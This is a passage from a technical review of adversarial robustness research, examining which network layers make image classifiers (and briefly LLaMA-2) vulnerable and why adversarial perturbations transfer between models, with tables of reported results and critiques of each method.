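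Swapping statistics between the networks distorts activations on both clean and attacked images, because each network's statistics fit its own weights. Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the robust network, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the ordinary one. If the robust network uses the ordinary network's statistics, an activation of 5 becomes 2 instead of 1 before the learned weights apply. An error in an early layer also affects more of the network than one in a late layer. The drop in clean accuracy from each swap is therefore a necessary control, because only a further drop under attack would suggest that the layer plays a role in robustness.

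Liu and colleagues found a similar ranking by adding noise during training. When they added it to only one hidden layer, the network was less robust the deeper that layer was. Adding noise to the first four layers worked best, and including more layers reduced robustness. They measured robustness with one-step FGSM attacks, which may overstate it. Their full method reached only 28.9% accuracy under PGD on a VGG-16, compared with 41.4% for ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

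### Fine-tuning the most critical layers

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, came to a different view of which layers need attention. Their method, CLAT, starts from a network that has already had some adversarial training, usually 50 passes over the data. It picks out the layers that seem to amplify attacks most, fine-tunes only those and freezes the others. To choose them, it first computes the "weakness" of the activations at each layer $i$:

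$$w_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|a_i(x+\delta) - a_i(x)\|_2\right]$$

where $N_i$ is the number of activations. The criticality index of the layer is then

$$C_i = \frac{w_i}{w_{i-1}}$$

Finding the worst perturbation separately for each layer would be slow, so Gopal and colleagues use one PGD attack on the final output for all layers. They then fine-tune the network to lower the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty on the change in the chosen layers' activations. Every ten passes, they recompute the index and choose new layers.

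The controls make the results more convincing. The table gives the figures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where CLAT tuned three layers at a time, or about 3.4% of the weights.

| Layers trained in the second half | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All, by ordinary adversarial training | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Critical layers, chosen again every ten passes | 59.5% | 49.5% |
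| Critical layers, chosen once | 54.2% | 46.1% |
| Random layers, chosen again regularly | 51.4% | 40.3% |

Choosing layers by the index worked clearly better than choosing them at random. But tuning the same critical layers throughout did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training, so the critical layers seem to change during training. Once training has repaired the worst layers, others become the most critical.

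The chosen layers were often in the middle or late part of the network. The top three in ResNet-50 were layers 34, 41 and 48, and the single layer that CLAT first tuned in VGG-19 was layer 9. Layer 1 also appears in several of the top-five lists, but its rank means little because there is no previous layer's weakness to divide by. Its index is therefore its own weakness, which depends on the attack budget.

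The index also depends on the number of activations. If a layer outputs a quarter as many activations as it receives and the typical change in each one stays the same, the norm of the change halves while $N_i$ falls to a quarter. The index is then 2, even though the layer did not amplify the change in a typical activation.

The network's wiring may matter even more. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and three "transition" layers merge and shrink the blocks' outputs. The top five layers on CIFAR-10 were 39, 14, 1, 3 and 88. Layers 14, 39 and 88 are the transition layers, if the network's weighted layers are numbered in order. The index compares each transition layer only with the layer just before it, although the transition layer's input comes from many layers. Gopal and colleagues found almost the same critical layers on CIFAR-100 and concluded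 that some layers are predisposed to learn fragile features. But the results would look much the same if the index partly reflected where blocks meet.

### Information lost in pooling

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the layers at which an attacked image stops resembling its true class. For each layer, they trained a generator, a network that turns that layer's activations into a realistic image while keeping the features relevant to the classifier's decision. They fed it the activations of an attacked image and passed the generated image through the original classifier. If the classifier labeled the generated image correctly, the activations at that layer still resembled the true class. A layer's vulnerability is the drop in the classifier's accuracy on these generated images compared with the previous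 layer.

The table shows their results for a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on MNIST digits.

| Layer | Accuracy on generated images, natural training | Drop, natural training | Drop, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2, with max pooling | 26.3% | 26.3 | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 0.1 |
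| Convolution 4, with max pooling | 9.9% | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable layers are those that lose the most information. Each max pooling step keeps one number out of four, and the attack changed which one it kept in 40.9% of cases at the first step and 18.1% at the second. They argue that this discards features the network needs for the correct label.

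This explanation does not fit the most vulnerable layer, the first convolution, which normally turns a one-channel image into many channels and so outputs more numbers than it receives. Zheng and colleagues attribute its score to a change in the "format" of the data, which is rather vague. The first layer's score is also 100% minus its accuracy, so it includes any mistakes the generator would make on clean images.

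As a remedy, they replaced max pooling with average pooling and trained the networks adversarially. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 82.0% to 87.5% on MNIST, but only from 45.7% to 47.1% for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of pooling turn four numbers into one, so they reduce the data equally. A simpler reason for the improvement may be that averaging cancels changes of opposite sign, whereas a single large change can determine the maximum.

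Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, studied the last pooling step, which reduces each channel's grid of activations to one number before classification. Suppose the changes in an $H \times W$ grid are independent, average zero and lie between $a$ and $b$. The probability that average pooling outputs a change of at least $\gamma$ is then at most

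$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

The bound shrinks as the grid grows. For a fixed probability, doubling both the height and the width halves $\gamma$. The corresponding bound for max pooling gets worse as the grid grows, because more entries give more chances of a large maximum.

These assumptions describe random noise. An attacker can instead push every entry in the same direction, so that averaging cancels nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is hard to meet in practice, so their experiments with attacks are better evidence. In those experiments, they varied the grid size in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by changing how far its filters move at each step.

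| Grid before the last pooling | Accuracy under PGD, average pooling | Accuracy under PGD, max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| 4 × 4 (standard) | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| 16 × 16 | 55.0% | 50.2% |

With average pooling, robustness was higher for an 8 × 8 grid than for the standard grid, even though the larger grid discards 63 of every 64 numbers instead of 15 of every 16. The amount discarded therefore seems to matter less than how the layer combines the numbers. Clean accuracy also rose with the 8 × 8 grid, from 82.6% to 84.1%, so part of the gain may come from a better classifier.

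### Whether the class survives in the middle of the network

In Zheng and colleagues' MNIST network, almost half of the attacked images no longer matched their true class after the first layer. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports nearly the opposite for a ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When an attack made the network give the wrong label, the early and intermediate activations still mostly matched the original class. Attacking one intermediate layer also had little effect on the classes indicated by other layers.

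Siddiqui and Breuel seem to disagree too. They plotted a ResNet-50's activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. The distributions of clean and attacked images were already clearly different after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. Adversarial training brought them much closer together.

These two findings are compatible because activations can move somewhere unusual and still indicate the right class. An attack might shift the activations for every cat image in the same odd direction without making them resemble those for dogs. The disagreement with Zheng and colleagues is harder to resolve, since the networks, datasets and ways of reading the activations all differ. But if the middle layers of a large ResNet still encode the right class, then its early layers preserved the information needed for the right answer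 in a disturbed form, and the later layers failed to use it.

### Collisions in feature space

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, start from a stricter idea of what it means for a layer to be at fault. They treat the first layers of a network, $f$, as a feature extractor and build on a distance that Bhagoji and colleagues introduced. Given two inputs from different classes, the distance is the smallest perturbation size at which their features can become identical:

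$$d(x_1, x_2) = \min\left\{\epsilon : f(x_1 + \delta_1) = f(x_2 + \delta_2),\; \|\delta_1\| \le \epsilon,\; \|\delta_2\| \le \epsilon\right\}$$

If changes within the attacker's limit can give a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog the same features, no later layers can label both altered photos correctly. The size of the changes needed across many pairs therefore limits how accurate any classifier using these features can be under attack.

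The problem is that many layers are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Such a layer never causes a collision, because the features of two altered images can match only if the images themselves match. The framework therefore treats the layer as perfectly robust however badly it distorts its input, since a later layer could in principle undo the distortion.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a first convolution with 64 channels at full resolution outputs 65,536. Layers that expand the data this much can easily be injective. All the vulnerability is then attributed to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, much as in Zheng and colleagues' account. Wang and Cullina regard this as a limitation because the measure gives no information about most of the layers in a convolutional network.

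The solution is to multiply the features by a random matrix with fewer outputs before looking for collisions. The layer diag(3, 0.5) from the two-layer example shows why this helps. The layer is injective, so two inputs collide only if they become identical. If they differ by 2 in the second coordinate, each has to move by 1.

If the projection adds the two activations, the outputs for the two inputs differ by only 1, because the layer halved the coordinate that separates them. A perturbation along the most sensitive direction changes the output by $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 3.04$ per unit, so the inputs collide when each moves by 0.16. With the same projection but without the layer, that distance would be 0.71. If the inputs differed in the first coordinate instead, the distance with the layer would be 0.99. The score is low when a layer shrinks the differences between classes and stretches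 other directions.

The projection makes the score informative but removes the guarantee. Later layers learn which features to combine, so they may avoid a collision that a random projection would cause. The score is best understood as a measure of how easily a simple classifier could use the features robustly.

### Gradient-weighted attribution in language models

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, wanted to know which layers of a language model to protect during compression. They scored each layer by its activations $h_i$ multiplied by the gradient of the loss $\ell$, and then compared clean and attacked text:

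$$a_i = \left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right\|_2, \qquad \Delta_i = \left|a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{adv}}\right|$$

The score $a_i$ estimates how much the loss would change if the layer's activations became zero. Unlike a layer's singular value, the score does not depend on how the weights are scaled, because the gradient halves when rescaling doubles the activations.

The study is about compressed models, but this analysis covered the original 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models from 2023 and versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. The embedding layer, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, had the highest $\Delta_i$ in every model. The last layer of each feed-forward block was always in the top four. In the 13-billion-parameter models, some attention layers also ranked highly.

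The embedding result is nearly unavoidable, because these attacks change the words and the embedding layer processes them first. A high $\Delta_i$ there shows where the attack enters, but it is weak evidence that the layer causes the vulnerability. Successful attacks also raise the loss and tend to increase gradients throughout the network, so $\Delta_i$ may be large wherever the activations and gradients were already large. Dai and colleagues' neuron score, which uses the change in activations, comes closer to measuring harm. A ranking of layers also needs their check, which restores the top-ranked parts to their clean values.

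### Why the verdicts differ

The studies of image classifiers disagree about which layers matter partly because they compare different things.

| Evidence | What it compares | Layers singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by Siddiqui and Breuel | Natural and adversarial training | Early, and also middle on ImageNet |
| Retraining by Bakiskan and colleagues | Natural and adversarial training | Early |
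| Swapped statistics by Liu and colleagues | An ordinary and a noise-trained network | Early |
| Criticality index by Gopal and colleagues | Layers within an adversarially trained network | Often middle or late |
| Generated images by Zheng and colleagues | Each layer with the one before it | First convolution and pooling |
| ANS by Panda | Total disturbance at each layer | Mostly middle |

ANS can peak in the middle layers even when the main cause is near the input. Suppose an attack changes the input by 3%, and four layers multiply the relative change by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The relative change after each layer is then 12%, 24%, 24% and 12%. ANS peaks at layers 2 and 3, although layer 1 has the largest factor. If adversarial training reduces that factor from 4 to 1, all four values fall to a quarter of their previous size.

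However, if each layer multiplied the change by a fixed factor, it would not matter which layer reduced it. Lowering the second factor from 2 to 0.5, for example, would reduce the final change just as much. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that perturbations "blow up" unless the early layers weaken them, but multiplication alone does not explain why the reduction must happen early.

Early layers can matter more only if the factors depend on the input each layer receives. That is likely in a real network, because a large enough disturbance switches ReLU units on or off and changes which values max pooling selects. Later layers then receive activations very unlike those of clean images. Late layers failed to learn when they followed eleven frozen, naturally trained layers, which fits this explanation.

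The results from CLAT need not contradict the retraining studies. Gopal and colleagues computed the index after 50 passes of adversarial training. If that training had already repaired much of the weakness in the early layers, the worst remaining amplification could well be in later layers. Computing the index before adversarial training and tracking it during training would test this.

### What retraining can prove

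Retraining experiments show that changing certain layers while keeping the others fixed changes the network's robustness. This causal evidence is stronger than any measurement of activations, but it does not show that each layer accounts for a certain share of the vulnerability. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, natural retraining of any one of the first three convolutions reduced accuracy under attack by 32 to 35 points. Those losses add up to about 101 points, although the network's accuracy under attack was only 48% before retraining.

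*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes when robustness in one part of a network can extend to the whole. It calls the robust part "semirobust" and requires a sufficient dependency between that part and each later layer. Robust early layers are therefore not enough if the later layers respond to them in the wrong way. This fits the ResNet that kept nine adversarially trained layers but had only 12.5% accuracy under attack after natural retraining of the others.

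A successful repair also doesn't show which layers cause the vulnerability. Liao and colleagues' denoiser, placed in front of Inception v3, made the network far more accurate on attacked images without changing any of its layers, but this doesn't mean that the lack of a denoiser caused the vulnerability. Similarly, early layers may be a good place to stop a perturbation even if much of the damage happens in later ones.

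## The argument from layer sensitivity to transfer

The measurements so far help explain why a single network is fragile. Transfer is harder to explain, because the perturbation comes from one network and the error occurs in another. Khrulkov and Oseledets's suggestion that false edges disrupt every image network is one version of an argument with four premises:

1. Some layer of the source model strongly amplifies the perturbation.
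2. The target model has a layer that does a similar job.
3. That layer amplifies the same input directions.
4. The target's later layers do not cancel the disturbance.

If all four hold for the same image, the perturbation should also disturb the target's output. Most sensitivity metrics provide evidence only for the first.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. To test the first, researchers have to measure amplification along the attack's own direction, at a realistic perturbation size, and compare it with the amplification of noise of the same size. The second requires a way to match layers between networks, such as a representation similarity score. The second premise matters only as a reason to expect the third, since a target layer that amplifies the same directions will do so whatever its function is.

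To test the third premise, researchers can compute a perturbation on the source, pass it through the target and measure how much the target's layer amplifies it. To test the fourth, they can restore that layer's clean activations while the target processes the attacked image and check whether the target gives the right answer again. Labiosa et al. and Dai et al. ran such restoration tests, but within single models.

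### Equal scores with different directions

Suppose the source's first layer is diag(3, 0.5) and the target's is diag(0.5, 3). Both layers have singular values of 3 and 0.5. The table uses the clean input (1, 1) and perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 0.1.

| | Source layer, diag(3, 0.5) | Target layer, diag(0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 3 | 3 |
| Root-mean-square amplification | 2.15 | 2.15 |
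| Relative activation change, layer's own worst perturbation | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Relative activation change, source's worst perturbation | 9.9% | 1.6% |

The two layers get the same score on every metric computed from one network at a time. But the target layer halves perturbations in the direction where the source layer triples them, so the worst perturbation for the source has the least effect on the target.

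In general, let the target layer's Jacobian $J$ have singular values $\sigma_i$ and input singular vectors $v_i$. For a perturbation $u$ of length 1,

$$\|Ju\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i \cdot u)^2$$

A scalar metric summarises the $\sigma_i$, which describe how fragile the layer is. Transfer also depends on the overlaps $v_i \cdot u$, which a score for either network alone does not determine.

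The overlap doesn't have to be large. The earlier matrix, with one singular value of 10 and 999 equal to 1, amplifies a typical random direction by a factor of about 1.05, but it amplifies a direction with a cosine of only 0.3 to its top singular vector by about 3.1. The layers' neurons don't have to correspond either, because reordering a layer's outputs changes which neurons respond to $u$ but not the size of the response.

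*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a measure by dividing the effect of the source's perturbation on the target by the effect of the target's own worst perturbation of the same size. For small perturbations, the attack is the top singular vector of the source's Jacobian, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. In the toy example, it is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

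Liang and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a ResNet18 trained on one image dataset, STL10, and applied them to five networks trained on another, CIFAR-10. The ratio was 0.61 for a ResNet50 and 0.54 for a ResNet18, but only 0.32 to 0.35 for AlexNet, LeNet and a fully connected network. These ratios are for whole networks, so they test the third and fourth premises together. Computing the same ratio at a hidden layer would test the third premise alone.

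### Gradient alignment

The most common explanation of transfer skips the layers and compares the two models' loss gradients. Let $g_F$ and $g_G$ be the gradients of the source and the target at the same image. For a small perturbation, the target's loss changes by

$$L_G(x+\delta) - L_G(x) \approx g_G \cdot \delta$$

With a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, the best attack on the source is $\delta = \epsilon\, g_F / \|g_F\|_2$. Substituting this gives

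$$L_G(x+\delta) - L_G(x) \approx \epsilon\,\|g_G\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The best attack on the target itself would raise the loss by $\epsilon\|g_G\|_2$. The transferred attack therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the possible increase, which is the gradient alignment.

For FGSM, which has a max-norm budget, the fraction is the share of the target's total absolute gradient on pixels where the source and target gradients have the same sign, minus the share on pixels where their signs differ. If the signs agree on pixels that hold 60% of that total, the fraction is 0.2.

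Fairly weak alignment can be enough for transfer. A cosine of 0.1 means the source's perturbation must be ten times as large as one made for the target to raise the target's loss by the same amount. But for a 224 by 224 colour image, 0.1 is still about 39 times the typical cosine for random noise. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that moderately enlarged perturbations fooled a second network far more often, while noise of the same size had almost no effect.

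Gradient alignment does not really compete with the layer account. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is

$$g = J_k^{\top} h_k$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian from the input to layer $k$ and $h_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. The directions that the first $k$ layers amplify are in $J_k$, and the later layers' response is in $h_k$. Alignment is what the third and fourth premises have to produce together.

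The formula also shows that the fourth premise is slightly too weak. Suppose both models amplify a disturbance in some direction threefold, but moving in that direction raises the source's loss and lowers the target's. Nothing cancels the disturbance, yet the attack makes the target more confident in the correct class. The later layers must therefore preserve the disturbance and also transform it so that it lowers the target's confidence in that class.

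### Testing whether gradients agree

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether two models' gradient signs are related. They trained substitute networks to imitate a target whose weights they could not see, using only the labels it gave to chosen inputs. For each pixel of the MNIST images, they counted how often the substitute's gradient was positive (a share $p$), how often the target's was (a share $q$), and how often both were (a share $r$). If the signs were independent, $r$ would be close to $pq$. The test statistic over $N$ images is

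$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \frac{(rN - pqN)^2}{pqN}$$

The values ranged from 61,403 to 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. Papernot and colleagues therefore rejected independence, with p-values below 0.00001.

These huge values come from a modest relationship measured on many images. If all 10,000 test images were used and positive and negative signs were equally common, a value of 61,403 would mean that the signs at a typical pixel agreed about 59% of the time, and 88,813 would mean about 61%. Agreement was higher at the centre of the image and on pixels relevant to each digit, where it should matter most for an attack.

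The statistic does not predict transfer well. The substitute with the same architecture as the target had the lowest value, yet its adversarial examples transferred best. This may be because squaring the differences makes systematic disagreement count as much as agreement, and the formula gives every pixel equal weight. The substitutes had also learned from the target's labels, which itself produced some agreement. Two independently trained networks would be a better test.

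Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*, varied the alignment more directly. Their network's neurons communicate by pulses, and each time the network runs, every neuron gets a new random rate at which its charge leaks away, so an attack computed on one random draw has to transfer to the next. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as they increased the randomness.

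| Variance of the random setting | Average gradient cosine | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 90.6% | 27.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 90.2% | 38.7% |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 88.1% | 38.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 84.6% | 40.5% |

Accuracy under attack rose as alignment fell, but almost all of the gain came from the first small drop in the cosine. Something besides alignment probably changed too. The draws also share all their trained weights, so they are much more alike than two separate models.

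In another experiment, Wang and colleagues randomised only one of the network's three segments at a time and recorded the network's lowest accuracy across several attacks. This was 26.4% with no randomness, 38.6% with a random first segment, 36.6% with a random second, 31.5% with a random third and 38.7% with all three random. Changing the early layers between the attack and the test therefore gave nearly the whole benefit. One would expect this if early layers largely determine which directions transfer, although Wang and colleagues did not report gradient cosines for each segment.

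### Smoothness and the bounds on transfer

The derivation above uses gradients at the clean image, but these may change before the perturbation reaches its full size. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train several models that don't share adversarial examples, includes this change in the theory. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the input moves. With $\beta = 0$ the gradient never changes, which is the linear case.

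Consider an attack that pushes both models towards one chosen wrong class. If no gradient is longer than $B$, the probability that it transfers is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+\bar{S})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model gives the wrong class on a clean image, and $\bar{S}$ is the highest gradient cosine over all inputs. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that has to follow both gradients does best by pointing midway between them, so it must make at least this much of a compromise with one of them.

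For example, let the average losses be 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\epsilon B = 2$ and $\beta = 0$. The limit on transfer is 20% for identical gradients and 12.6% for perpendicular ones. If curvature increases $\beta\epsilon^2$ to 0.9, the limit for perpendicular gradients rises to 29%, so they guarantee little unless the models are also smooth.

*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer, which rises with gradient similarity. As printed, the bound is never above zero, even for a model paired with itself, where every successful attack transfers. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which is very loose here. The bound is more useful as a guide to which quantities matter than as an estimate of transfer.

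The experiments support the point about smoothness. One group of models trained only to have perpendicular gradients had 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, but 0% under 50-step PGD with half that budget. The gradients at the clean images may well have been perpendicular, but an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step could still find a perturbation that fooled the group. Adding the full smoothness penalty raised accuracy under PGD to 50.5%. However, smoothing also makes each individual model harder to fool, so not all of this gain comes from reduced transfer.

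Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied the same two factors from the attacker's side. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes a model a better source for transfer attacks, while a large budget makes it a worse one. They measured smoothness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over images. As the budget grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with ordinary target models kept falling. They argue that transfer rises while the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment, and falls after that.

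Smoothness can therefore help or hinder transfer. It makes the gradient at the clean image a better guide to the whole region around it. As the perturbation grows, smoothness preserves the relationship between two models' gradients, whether they start out aligned or perpendicular.

The table gives some of their transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for PGD at 4/255. SAM trains a model to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another.

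| How the source was trained | Target ResNet50 | Target VGG16 | Target DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.3% | 42.3% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | 50.3% | 65.3% |
| Penalty on the input Jacobian | 74.2% | 65.8% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 64.3% | 88.5% |
| SAM and the Jacobian penalty | 83.1% | 70.1% | 91.5% |
| Strong CutMix | 13.5% | 10.8% | 15.1% |

The Jacobian penalty result is the most damaging to a simple version of the layer account. The penalty discourages the network from amplifying small input changes, which is what many sensitivity metrics measure, yet perturbations from the source trained with it transferred better. Bakiskan and colleagues found that adversarial training also limits how much perturbations grow through the layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate amount of it can improve a source. So the first premise may require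 only enough amplification for the attack to succeed on the source, and sensitivity beyond that does not necessarily make the source better.

It is less certain why alignment falls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples and altered images shift the training data away from the data the target learned from. CutMix fits this idea, since it reduced both alignment and transfer.

### Local linearity and decision boundaries

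Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler reason for the alignment. Networks trained on the same task might behave roughly like the same linear classifier, because learning algorithms that generalise learn similar weights from different samples of the data. If so, the networks would have similar gradients almost everywhere.

Linearity alone would not be enough to explain transfer. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) gives an example of two linear classifiers that label the same training data perfectly while relying on different inputs. Each classifier's steepest direction runs parallel to the other's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, so moving an input in that direction never changes the other's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on the claim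 that training finds similar weights, which would supply the third premise. Linearity explains why many small changes can add up to a large one, which is closer to the first premise.

Charles and colleagues proved that accurate linear classifiers must share at least one harmful direction. Let the labels $y_i$ be +1 or −1, and let $w^*$ be the weights of the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A standard result gives $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Now take any other classifier, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, that labels every training example correctly with a score of at least $\gamma > 0$ on the right side. Then

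$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0$$

Moving an example of class $y$ along $-y\,w^*$ steadily lowers the classifier's score for the correct class until the predicted label changes. This direction depends only on the data, so it works on every classifier that fits the data. The result also extends to classifiers trained on separate samples and to some two-layer ReLU networks.

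The theorem does not limit how far the image has to move. Turning a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7 changes the label in every accurate classifier, but the result is not an adversarial example. Real attacks also follow the source model's gradient, which may not be the shared direction. The geometry therefore makes shared directions plausible but does not explain why small perturbations transfer.

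Their experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea of a common linear classifier. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Perturbations from the neural networks fooled the linear classifiers much more often than random noise did, but perturbations from the linear classifiers fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than noise did. If the networks behaved like a linear classifier trained on the same kind of data, the linear classifiers' perturbations should have transferred well to them.

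Papernot and colleagues had more success with linear sources. Perturbations from a logistic regression model, which is linear, made a digit classifier hosted by Google misclassify 88.9% of images. But they could not find out what kind of model Google used, and the perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

Scalar metrics can help explain the asymmetry. A cosine is the same in both directions, so gradient alignment cannot explain why one model's perturbations work on another but not the reverse. The first-order formula also contains $\|g_G\|_2$, the length of the target's gradient. Among targets with similar alignment and confidence on clean images, the more sensitive ones should be easier to fool. This could partly explain why transfer in Kuvshinova and colleagues' sparse attack depended so much on the target.

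### Shared non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the shared directions to the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed perturbation. If a useful feature is non-robust, an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards any signal that improves accuracy, so two networks trained on the same task should learn many of the same non-robust features.

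To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. They trained networks on it from scratch and tested them on normal, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
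| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog were relabeled "cat", for example, a network that learned from a dog's visible features would learn the wrong answer. The 43.7% accuracy, far above the 10% expected by chance, must therefore come from signals in the perturbations. Those signals came from one network and helped a different network classify normal images correctly.

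To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on images altered using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this pattern, but five architectures is a small sample, and some may learn more easily from any unusual dataset.

Adversarial examples also have sources other than non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues point to perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. These perturbations fool a network, but another network cannot learn to classify normal images from them.

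This theory supplies the second and third premises, because it explains why separate networks would respond to the same directions, but it competes with one reading of the first. If a layer amplifies a faint pattern because the pattern helps classification, then removing the amplification may reduce the network's accuracy. On this view, the vulnerability is caused by the data, and high layer sensitivity is how it appears inside the network.

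### Alignment before accuracy improves

A result from the start of training is difficult to explain with the features theory. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) gave two fully connected networks different random weights and trained them on separate batches of cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. Before training, their adversarial perturbations for the same test image were almost perpendicular, as random directions would be. After a single training step on 128 images, the average angle was below 40 degrees. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth.

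BenShmuel traced the effect to the first layer. Each neuron in that layer has a list of weights, one per input value, and the first training step changes all of these lists in related directions. The average angle between the changes in two different networks was 74 to 76 degrees, compared with about 89 degrees for unrelated directions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the smallest angle among 100,000 pairs of random vectors with the same number of entries was 85 degrees.

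A likely reason is that in a fully connected first layer, the change to neuron $j$'s weights is a weighted sum of the training images:

$$\Delta w_j \propto \sum_i s_{ij}\, x_i$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the error signal that reaches the neuron for image $i$. Photographs have a lot in common, above all smooth changes in brightness, so these sums tend to resemble one another even if the batches have no images in common. The input gradient is in turn a weighted sum of the neurons' weight lists, $g = \sum_j h_j w_j$. If one large step makes those lists similar across two networks, their perturbations become similar too. This would satisfy the third premise in a particular layer, before either network had learned anything useful about cats and dogs.

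The size of the step affects alignment. The optimiser Adam moves almost every weight by the full learning rate on its first step, however small the gradient is, and it produced stronger alignment than ordinary gradient descent at the same learning rate. Two pairs of networks trained with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 reached similar accuracy, but the angles between their perturbations remained very different. BenShmuel suspects this difference began in the first steps. If so, part of the measured transfer may come from similar training settings, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's settings might do worse than the experiments suggest.

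Alignment of this kind is not enough for attacks to transfer. A network that performs at chance has almost no reliable answers for an attack to overturn. BenShmuel also replaced every angle $a$ above 90 degrees with $180 - a$, so two perturbations that pointed in exactly opposite directions counted as perfectly aligned, even though an attack on one network would then lower the other's loss. The experiment shows that the networks quickly become sensitive along the same lines in input space, but not whether the same direction along each line raises the loss in both. Learning the same labels would tend to make those directions match, so early alignment and shared features may explain different parts of transfer.

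## Shared sensitivity of convolutional layers to image frequencies

Most image networks in transfer studies begin with convolutional layers, whose design largely determines which patterns they can amplify, whatever weights they learn. This is a reason to expect two such networks to be sensitive to the same directions, even if they share no training images or settings.

### Why a convolution amplifies waves

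A convolution applies the same short list of weights, called a kernel, at every position. Take a single row of $N$ pixels whose ends wrap around, so that the last pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first pixel. With kernel weights $w_q$, the layer computes

$$y_j = \sum_q w_q\, x_{j+q}$$
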